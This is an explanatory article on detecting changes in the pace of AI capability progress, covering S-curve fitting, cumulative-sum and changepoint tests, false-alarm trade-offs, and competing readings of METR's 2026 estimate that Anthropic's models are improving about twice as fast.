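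Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval starting at 5.3 hours, was harder to reconcile with the curve. METR measured it on the newer tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons. The largest increase for any model measured on both suites was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by that much gives 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours, which is still just below the interval. The estimate also depends on METR's methods. METR found that excluding publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still well above the raised ceiling.

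The two-part model's forecast was also too low. At METR's old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.9 hours to about 6 hours by July 2026, roughly where the forecast starts to flatten. By May, the low end of Claude Mythos Preview's interval was already 8.5 hours, and in November Kinniment and colleagues still reported rapid improvement.

The old exponential also did poorly. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that it implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, in case the faster recent pace continued, and her 80th percentile at 40 hours. By March she considered these forecasts much too conservative. METR's later estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is close to her 80th percentile.

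A second version of the S-curve paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. That more modest claim agrees with the Bayesian reanalysis, in which an S-curve for ability fitted as well as the other shapes. The failure of a midpoint in June 2025 counts against one particular S-curve, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling would have been consistent with the same data.

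### Why the midpoint of an S-curve is hard to find

The usual S-curve has the formula

*h*(*t*) = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *m* the date of the midpoint and *k* the early growth rate. Well before the midpoint, this is almost equal to

*L*e^(−*km*) × e^(*kt*),

which is plain exponential growth. The data then reveal *k* and the product *L*e^(−*km*), but not *L* and *m* separately. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the early curve looks the same. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, ceilings of 10 hours and 10,000 hours correspond to midpoints about three and a half years apart. METR gives this as a reason not to fit S-curves to its data: tiny changes in the early readings produce wildly different ceilings.

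The next table shows how slowly the S-curve drops away from the exponential.

| Time relative to the midpoint | S-curve's shortfall below the exponential |
|---|---|
| 5 doubling times before | 3% |
| 3 doubling times before | 11% |
| 1 doubling time before | 33% |
| At the midpoint | 50% |
| 1 doubling time after | 67% |

METR's intervals have typically extended by a factor of two in each direction. A model released at the midpoint of a logistic curve would fall at half the exponential forecast, which is the edge of its interval. Several models together would reveal the bend somewhat earlier. But the shortfall is only 11% three doubling times before the midpoint, or about a year at the current pace, and that is too small to detect in these data. The absence of any slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about whether one will begin within the next year or two.

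Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found the same difficulty in epidemics. They fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spain's active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model fitted well, but its 95% forecast range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that cases would peak as a result of the lockdown. Cases did peak, around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

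Poor data were not the main cause of the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model, using settings under which the lockdown would fail to control the epidemic. When they fitted the model to the growth phase of these data, it still allowed a wide range of paths, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

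A visible bend was not a reliable sign of a peak either. When a weak lockdown slows an epidemic, the curve bends, but growth remains exponential. The AI curve could also bend without levelling off, though for a different reason. Ge and colleagues themselves say that gains from larger base models were running out before reasoning models appeared. An analyst who correctly saw that slowdown in 2024 could have forecast a plateau just before progress sped up.

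### How long to expect a trend to last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that this doesn't help predict when. His leading example is the S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues, which the next model to come out exceeded by a wide margin. He also cites the United Nations, which has repeatedly and wrongly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters, who made the same mistake with solar power. These failures are hand-picked, and Alexander also gives an example of growth that did stop. The air speed record levelled off at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster technology.

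Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend, such as the cost of data centres and the supply of new training methods. Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their plateau depends on whether another breakthrough comes, and they leave that question to AI experts. For someone without such knowledge, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *s*) chance of lasting another *s* years. Counting from 2019, AI progress has lasted seven years, so the median forecast is another seven, and the chance that it stops within two is 22%.

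The answer depends heavily on the start date. Alexander counts from when rapid improvement began, which suits the question of whether AI will keep improving at all. To estimate how long the current pace will last, the count should start with the reasoning models of September 2024. That pace has lasted a little over two years, so the same rule gives a 47% chance that it will change within the next two. The rule doesn't predict whether the pace would slow down or speed up further.

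## Detecting a change of pace: changepoint methods and false alarms

The waiting times calculated so far are for a single test on a date chosen in advance. Analysts who follow AI progress check the record again whenever a new model comes out, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the pace hasn't changed, running a 5% test ten times as data are steadily added gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Engineers who monitor production lines for faults have the same problem, and their methods work for any series of readings.

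### The cumulative-sum test

Walter Shewhart's early control charts for factories raise an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. This method is simple but slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier readings (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive readings.

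The analyst first expresses each reading as its distance above the old trend, in units of the noise (one unit is one standard deviation). To detect a shift of one noise unit, the analyst then does the following with each new reading:

1. Subtract 0.5 from it.
2. Add the result to a running sum.
3. If the sum is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm if the sum has reached a chosen threshold.

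In symbols, the sum after reading *n* is

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − 0.5).

The 0.5 is halfway between the old average, 0, and the new one, 1. If the noise is normally distributed, *x* − 0.5 is the reading's log likelihood ratio for the new average against the old. The sum therefore measures the evidence for a recent change. Resetting it to zero prevents a long period without a change from making it so negative that a later alarm is delayed.

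In this invented example the shift happens between the fourth and fifth readings, and the threshold is 3.

| Reading | Distance above old trend | After subtracting 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
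| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 (alarm) |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm at the sixth reading after the shift, although every reading is less than 2 units above the old trend. A Shewhart chart with the same rate of false alarms would have its limit at about 2.4 units, so it would not have raised an alarm at any of these readings. On average, the Shewhart chart takes about 12 readings to detect a shift of this size, roughly twice as many as the cumulative sum.

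The test also works for a change of pace, which moves the readings further and further from the old trend. The capability index in the earlier worked example gains 15 points a year, has six releases a year and scatters by 2 points. Without noise, the sum would pass 3 at the third release after the change if the pace doubles (6 months), the fourth if it rises by half (8 months), and the seventh if it rises by a fifth (14 months). These waits are close to the earlier ones for seeing that the index has left its old trend. As before, the alarm doesn't show whether a jump or a faster pace caused it.

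### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Before a change, each reading lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, or leaves it at zero. Only a run of high readings can carry it to the threshold, and the chance of such a run falls exponentially as the threshold rises. After a shift of one noise unit, each reading raises the sum by 0.5 on average, so the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. Tables from the software company SAS give the average number of readings:

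| Threshold | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a shift of 0.5 units | 1 unit | 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold by 1 nearly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection of a one-unit shift by two more readings. At six releases a year, a threshold of 3 gives one false alarm in about 20 years and a detection delay of 13 months, while a threshold of 5 gives one false alarm in 155 years and a delay of 21 months.

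These figures assume that the analyst knows the old trend and the size of the noise, and that errors are independent. If errors carry over from one release to the next, runs of high readings are more common and false alarms happen several times as often.

No other method can do much better. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms, and let *D* be the information per reading, meaning the average log likelihood ratio after the change. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

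ln(γ)/*D*.

Lorden worked at Caltech, and much of this early work grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024). For normal noise and a shift of θ noise units, *D* is θ²/2. With a shift of one unit and γ = 100, the formula gives 4.6/0.5, or about 9 readings, which would take 18 months at six releases a year.

The true limit in this case is shorter, because the formula is exact only as γ becomes very large. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delays numerically:

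| Readings between false alarms, γ | Formula, ln(γ)/*D* | Calculated worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 14.8 |

Moustakides proved in 1986 that no method has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum, so the right-hand column gives the shortest worst-case delay possible for each γ. For γ = 100, it is about a year at six releases a year. The formula overestimates the delay by about three and a half readings in each row, but it describes the trade-off well. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds four to five readings to the delay. For a shift half as large, *D* is a quarter as large, and the same improvement adds about 18 readings, or three years.

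All this assumes that the analyst knows how large the shift will be. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version for shifts of unknown size, which computes the sum for every plausible size and uses the largest sum. When false alarms are rare, it detects the shift nearly as quickly as a test designed for the true size, but the analyst has to keep the whole record and repeat the calculation with every new reading.

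### Searching for the date of a break

An analyst looking back over a record usually wants to know whether and when the pace changed. The standard tool is segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a break. For each possible break date, the analyst calculates how much the break reduces the squared errors, divides that reduction by the noise variance, and keeps the date with the largest result.

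If the analyst chose the break date before seeing the data, the reduction exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of series that have no break. If the analyst instead tries many dates and keeps the best, that date will fit some accidental bend in the noise, so the threshold must be higher. Donald Andrews published the correct thresholds for such searches in 1993. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record, the 5% threshold is about 8.7. An analyst who searches and still uses 3.84 gets a false alarm in roughly one in three series that have no break.

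Andrews's figure applies to a change in a level or a coefficient. When two trend lines have to meet at the break, neighbouring break dates fit almost equally well, so the search has fewer distinct chances to produce a false alarm. The threshold is therefore somewhat lower than 8.7, though still well above 3.84.

The higher threshold delays detection. To reach 8.7 with 80% power, the squared departures must add up to about 14.4 times the noise variance, up from 7.85. The wait to detect a jump grows in the same proportion, by 83%, but the wait to detect a change of pace grows by at most about 22%, because the evidence for it increases with the cube of the time since the change.

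### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested how soon this method would detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated a history of models and benchmarks with known capabilities, then recovered an index from the scores in the same way as for real models. They fitted two lines to the frontier models, one before and one after a break date estimated from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a set threshold.

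In the appendix's example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years, and capability rises by 3.5 units in total before any acceleration. Model capabilities scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, which is less than two months of progress. The 30 benchmarks rise steadily in difficulty. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

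With noise at its baseline level and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Detection was 27% faster on average when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became 4.1 times as long when noise rose from half to four times its baseline level. The earlier formula for leaving an old trend predicts almost the same figure, a fourfold wait for an eightfold increase in noise.

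The estimate of two to three months depends on the number of models per year. With the other example settings unchanged, the same formula gives 2.4 months for 60 models a year and just over five months for six a year, which is about the number that enter the record in the earlier worked example. Real models also differ in ability much more than the simulated ones, which all follow one trend closely. The equation in the appendix includes scatter only before the acceleration. If the simulation did the same, detection was easier than it would be in practice.

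The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without any acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the pace has doubled in one out of ten cases that an analyst examines, and the method detects every doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, only 23% of its alarms are real. The share is 44% with a false-alarm rate of 14%, and 17% with a rate of 54%.

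The high rate of false alarms also casts doubt on the detection times. Ho and colleagues were surprised that the size of the acceleration hardly affected how long detection took. The method detected a fourfold pace only slightly sooner than a doubled or an eightfold one. By the formula, an eightfold pace should take about a quarter as long to detect as a doubled one. A likely explanation is that many of the early detections would have happened without an acceleration.

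A test that uses a fixed ratio of slopes is prone to false alarms by chance. Soon after a supposed break, the second line is fitted to only a few models and its slope is very uncertain, yet the required ratio stays the same. A test that divided the change in slope by its standard error, with a threshold adjusted for the search over possible breakpoints, would require a larger change while data are scarce. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on sequential testing. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

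It is also unclear exactly which simulations the 38% applies to. The main text reports accelerations of two, four and eight times, with either a quarter or all of the models speeding up, but the appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and five times, with either a tenth or all of them speeding up.

### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues then ran the method on real scores from 2023 onwards. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the 2 they required, so there was no alarm. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, the estimated ratio was about 1.7, with a break in mid-2024.

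A rule that treats 1.95 as nothing and 2.0 as an acceleration throws away information. It is more useful to ask how large a reduction in squared errors such a break should produce. If it falls halfway through a record of *T* years, the expected reduction is about

*m*δ²*T*³/(192σ²),

where *m* is the number of readings a year, δ the change of pace and σ the noise. On Epoch AI's public scale the pace rose by about 7 points a year. With six readings a year and a scatter of 2 points, as in the worked example, a record of 2.8 years gives an expected reduction of about 8. This is roughly the length that Ho and colleagues had, and the result is on the borderline of the 8.7 threshold.

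A four-year record would give about 25, so the break is unlikely to be due to noise if errors are independent. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, only a third of the evidence remains and the result is borderline again. Epoch AI also dated the break to April 2024 using a four-year record, but its result is not a separate confirmation because both analyses use largely the same models and benchmarks.

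METR's time horizon is a partly separate check. METR mentioned in its original 2025 report that the horizon might have started doubling faster in 2024, every three to five months instead of every seven. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this.

Six points can suggest a speed-up of that size but can't establish it. Suppose the six models came out evenly over a year and their horizons varied around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, which matches METR's usual interval of a factor of two in each direction. The standard error of the slope is then 0.6 doublings a year. A change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time is a rise from 1.7 to 3 doublings a year, or just over two standard errors. That would pass a 5% test if METR had chosen the date of the change in advance and knew the size of the noise. If METR had searched the data for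 the date, the rise would need to be nearly three standard errors to pass.

METR later found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which supported the suggestion and meant that it no longer depended on six models. The size of the speed-up is less certain. Epoch AI's analysis of the time horizon found an acceleration of only 40%, beginning in October 2024, whereas a drop in doubling time from seven months to four is an acceleration of 75%.

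Readers also disagree about what kind of change it was. One who commented on *METR Time Horizons* looked at the horizons for 80% success instead of 50%. In that graph, progress seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly, and then return to its earlier slope after o3, but at a higher level. This would make the change a jump, spread over a year or so. Another reader thought the difference between the two graphs suggested that measurement error had inflated the latest 50% horizons. Both readers judged a few points by eye, so this is weak evidence.

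The separate question of a break in Anthropic's own models in late 2025 depends on even shorter records.

### Has global warming accelerated?

Global temperature has risen by roughly 0.2 °C a decade since the 1970s. After the record heat of 2023, many people asked whether warming had sped up, and climate scientists disagreed, even though they have a much longer record than we have for capabilities.

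In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues examined four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 with changepoint models that allow for autocorrelation. Most of the records showed no change in the rate of warming since the 1970s. The researchers also calculated that the rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for their method to detect a recent change, so a smaller acceleration could have been under way undetected.

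A year later Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reached a different result. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output had affected temperature, and subtracted these effects before testing for a change. In the adjusted data, warming since about 2015 was significantly faster than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

The main difference was the noise. El Niño can warm or cool a year by a tenth of a degree or more, and an eruption can cool two or three years in a row. Suppose yearly temperatures scatter around the trend by 0.1 °C and the rate of warming rises from 0.02 to 0.03 °C a year. The formula for a change of pace gives a wait of 13 years if the analyst knows the date of the change, and up to 16 if not. If the adjustment halves the scatter, these waits fall to about 8 and 10 years. A change that began in the early or mid-2010s would be too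 recent to detect in the raw data, but could be barely detectable in the adjusted data. Foster and Rahmstorf also had data for 2024, which was hotter still.

Both findings can be right, because one describes the raw temperatures and the other describes them after known disturbances have been removed. The adjusted result depends on estimating the effects of those disturbances correctly. If the calculation underestimates how much warming the latest El Niño caused, some of that warming stays in the data and looks like acceleration. Changes in El Niño are at least well measured, independently of global temperature. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to retest older and newer models with the same tools and settings, which would remove one known source of scatter.

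### Choosing a threshold

Researchers conventionally accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, whatever the consequences of an error. Someone who has to act on an alarm should instead weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a late one.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a method by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev that makes this comparison directly. The analyst starts with an estimate of how often changes happen, then calculates after each reading the probability that a change has already occurred, and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough. This rule gives the lowest possible total of the average delay and a penalty for false alarms.

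The next table uses their simulations of a one-unit shift that has a 1% chance of happening at each reading. The penalty for a false alarm is the number of readings of delay that would be equally bad. The last column gives the range of penalties for which each row has the lowest total of the four.

| Sound the alarm when the probability of a change reaches | Chance of a false alarm | Average delay in readings | Best if a false alarm is as bad as a delay of |
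|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 6.9 | Up to 30 readings |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 | 30 to 95 readings |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 | 95 to 930 readings |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 | More than 930 readings |

With six readings a year, a delay of 30 readings is five years and a delay of 95 is almost sixteen. A false-alarm chance of about 6% therefore suits only someone who would rather learn of a real change five years late than act on a false one. This is too cautious for most people who follow AI progress, because if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year of delay.

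A simple approximation shows how the threshold should depend on the costs. Suppose real changes come once every *N* readings on average, and a false alarm is as bad as *F* readings of delay. Between two real changes there are about *N*/γ false alarms, which cost *FN*/γ, and the delay costs about ln(γ)/*D*. The total is lowest when

γ = *DFN*.

If the pace of AI progress changes every four years, or 24 readings, and a false alarm is as bad as 10 readings of delay, then for a one-unit shift γ, the average number of readings between false alarms, should be 0.5 × 10 × 24 = 120. A cumulative-sum test with a threshold of 3 gives almost exactly that. If a false alarm is ten times as bad, γ should be 1,200, which requires a threshold a little above 5 and delays detection by about four more readings.

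The right threshold therefore depends on what the alarm is for. If an alarm only leads someone to retest the latest models, a false one wastes a few days of work, so even Ho and colleagues' method, with its false-alarm rate of 38%, can be useful. A government deciding whether to halt a training run, or a company deciding whether to double its spending, would lose far more by acting on a false alarm.

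Two tests in sequence can serve both purposes. Suppose the first test has a false-alarm rate of 38%, and each alarm leads to a second test at the 5% level, on new tasks and new models. If the errors in the two tests are independent, both will give a false alarm about 2% of the time. The second test has to use fresh data because the high scores that set off the first alarm would count again in a reanalysis of the same data.

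## A jump, a faster pace or a compounding one: Anthropic's models in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. That model's score alone was far enough above the company's earlier trend to set off an alarm of this kind. The record grew to include more models over the next seven months, but analysts still disagree about whether Anthropic's progress jumped, moved to a faster pace or began to compound.

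### Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models, so its scores can't be compared with public ones. Until early 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year along a nearly straight line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored about 161, a gain that would have taken six months at the old pace.

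In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic expressed the change as a slope ratio. It chose a breakpoint, fitted the trend on either side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The result depended heavily on the breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
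| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks more than doubled the ratio, although no score had changed. Suppose one model lies *E* points above an old line with slope *b*, and the analyst draws a new line to it from a point on the old line Δ years earlier. The slope ratio is then

1 + *E*/(*b*Δ).

When only one model is above the trend, the ratio of the new slope to the old depends mostly on when the analyst assumes the change began. For a model 6 points above a trend of 15.5 points a year, the ratio is 3.3 if the new line starts two months before the model, 2.0 if it starts four and a half months before, and 1.4 if it starts a year before. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

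One explanation was that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model. Leaked information placed it in a new tier above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fitted this explanation well because it scored on the old trend. But Greenblatt's guess at the computing power used to train Mythos Preview was roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, so the model may have been large only by Anthropic's standards.

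Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI. In Epoch AI's public index, which does not include Mythos Preview, the record rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 15 points a year, about the same rate as since 2024. Claude Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to hold the record since at least November 2025, so Anthropic could speed up a great deal without the industry's frontier speeding up.

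A third possibility was a lasting change of pace. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. It admitted that this was the claim it could least support in public. If that is right, Mythos Preview was not an example of AI speeding up its own development, but better research methods could still have produced a lasting increase in pace.

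### METR's assessment in November

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the project from 12 August, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

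Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so the answer would have been uncertain even with full access.

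The public part of the case consists mainly of AECI scores. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

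*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same figures for the alternative analyses. The overall judgment also relies on the redacted evidence, and Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous about that judgment.

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or scale. According to Brinsa, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The scale would not matter if METR could compare the slopes immediately before and after the break, but it had to average over the 19 months before and the 12 months after. Scores rose by more than 50 points in that time, so stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale changes the ratio of the slopes.

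METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Bot Mutiny also notes METR's warning that models increasingly saturate Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest scores the least precise.

METR's estimate is only partly a new test of the alarm raised in the spring, because the data include Mythos Preview's high score as well as new evidence from later models. METR dated the unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to them, which put them on the same timeline as public releases.

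### Four readings of the scores

The simplest reading is a jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public models but not of the full record. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic system card, to 1.9. If there had only been a jump, adding later models that improved at the old pace would have lowered the ratio.

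The earlier formula for telling a faster pace from a jump supports this view, though only just. With a scatter of 2 points and a rise in pace from 15.5 to 29 points a year, an analyst who has six public models a year needs about eight months of data after the jump. An analyst who has twelve models a year, including internal ones, needs just under seven months. METR's data end almost seven months after Mythos Preview.

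A second reading combines a jump with a smaller change of pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, with a jump at Mythos Preview and a separate slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times when dprkay started it ten weeks later to give researchers time to use the model. Both versions seem to match the scores well, but dprkay gives no interval for either. By the same formula, it would take more than eight months to distinguish a rise in slope of this size from a jump alone.

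The slope in the redrawn graph also depends on which models the analyst includes. Without the Mythos models, the trend is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was partly training its smaller models on Mythos outputs, which would let them catch up quickly and then slow down.

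In the third reading, each company doubled its pace once, at a different time. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, argues this in response to METR's report. Nostalgebraist divides the frontier by company and finds that the industry-wide break of 2024 was a break in OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's slope did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025, a change that also appears in the public index. The industry's frontier followed OpenAI after the first break and Anthropic after the second, rather than doubling its pace twice.

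On this account, both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. The same cause would explain both companies' breaks, and nobody attributed OpenAI's in 2024 to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. The account also fits the steady pace of the public frontier in early 2026. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the change that METR measured. Anthropic would have to have scaled up that kind of training much later than it first used it.

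Cotra argues for the fourth reading, a compounding pace. If better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. dprkay also thinks the pace may have risen in steps, to about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and to twice that old rate only recently, which would look much like a smooth upward curve.

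The readings give different forecasts for AECI. The next table starts from the old pace of 15.5 points a year. The compounding case assumes a pace of 29 points a year in October 2026 that doubles over the following year. Cotra's argument does not specify that rate.

| Reading | Gain from October 2026 to October 2027 | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at Mythos Preview only | 16 points | New models fall below the 29-point trend |
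| Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 25 points | Smaller models stop catching up with Mythos models |
| One doubling at each company | 29 points | No second doubling at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Compounding pace | 42 points | Later models beat the 29-point trend by growing margins |

A year of data should therefore separate the first reading from the last. The middle two differ by only 4 points by then, twice the assumed scatter of a single score, and a new jump could hide that difference.

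### Why the scores can't yet show compounding

Suppose Anthropic's pace had risen evenly from 15.5 points a year in October 2025 to 43 in October 2026. The average would be about 29, the same as if the pace had changed once to 29 and stayed there. The scores would differ from their best straight line by only 2.3 points at each end of the year and by half as much in the middle.

With twelve models and a scatter of 2 points, a test at the 5% level would detect that bend only about 40% of the time, even though the compounding is very strong, with the pace nearly tripling within a year. The calculation also assumes independent errors, which several of METR's points probably don't have. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and may be earlier or later versions of the same model. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress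 at the new pace.

Slower compounding takes much longer to detect. If the pace starts at 29 points a year in October 2025 and rises by 7 points a year each year, the bend becomes detectable after about two years, in autumn 2027. If the yearly rise is 3 points instead, detection takes about three years. Using the whole record since March 2024 does not solve the problem, because a smooth curve can look like a kink between the old pace and the new one. Even with twelve models a year and a break exactly in the middle, telling the curve from the kink would take about three and a half years of data. METR had 2.6 years, with fewer models in the early part.

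### Compute, hiring and help from AI

Evidence about the causes of an acceleration can arrive sooner than evidence from the scores. For example, if Anthropic's progress had sped up only because its training compute was growing faster, it would slow again when spending on compute reached a limit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

This finding does not completely rule out a jump from a larger model. A company's compute can grow steadily on average even if one model is unusually large and the next ones are small. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on trend, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below it. That would explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 without any change in the growth of compute. METR examined training compute data that could settle the point, but the data aren't public.

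Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. But Anthropic was already hiring quickly before October 2025, and that growth helped to sustain the old pace, so only faster hiring or better hires could account for a change. Anthropic redacted another researcher's preferred explanation, a factor unrelated to AI.

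METR thinks such factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate.

Speeding up AI progress a little requires speeding up researchers much more. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as labour, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

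Cotra works backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

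The kind of gain depends on how AI's help changes over time. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive once and then improves no further as an assistant. Progress speeds up at first, but new ideas become harder to find and the pace drifts back towards its old rate, so the lasting effect is a jump. To sustain a faster pace, AI's help has to keep growing, and for the pace to compound, that help has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. The most useful evidence is therefore how quickly the help is increasing.

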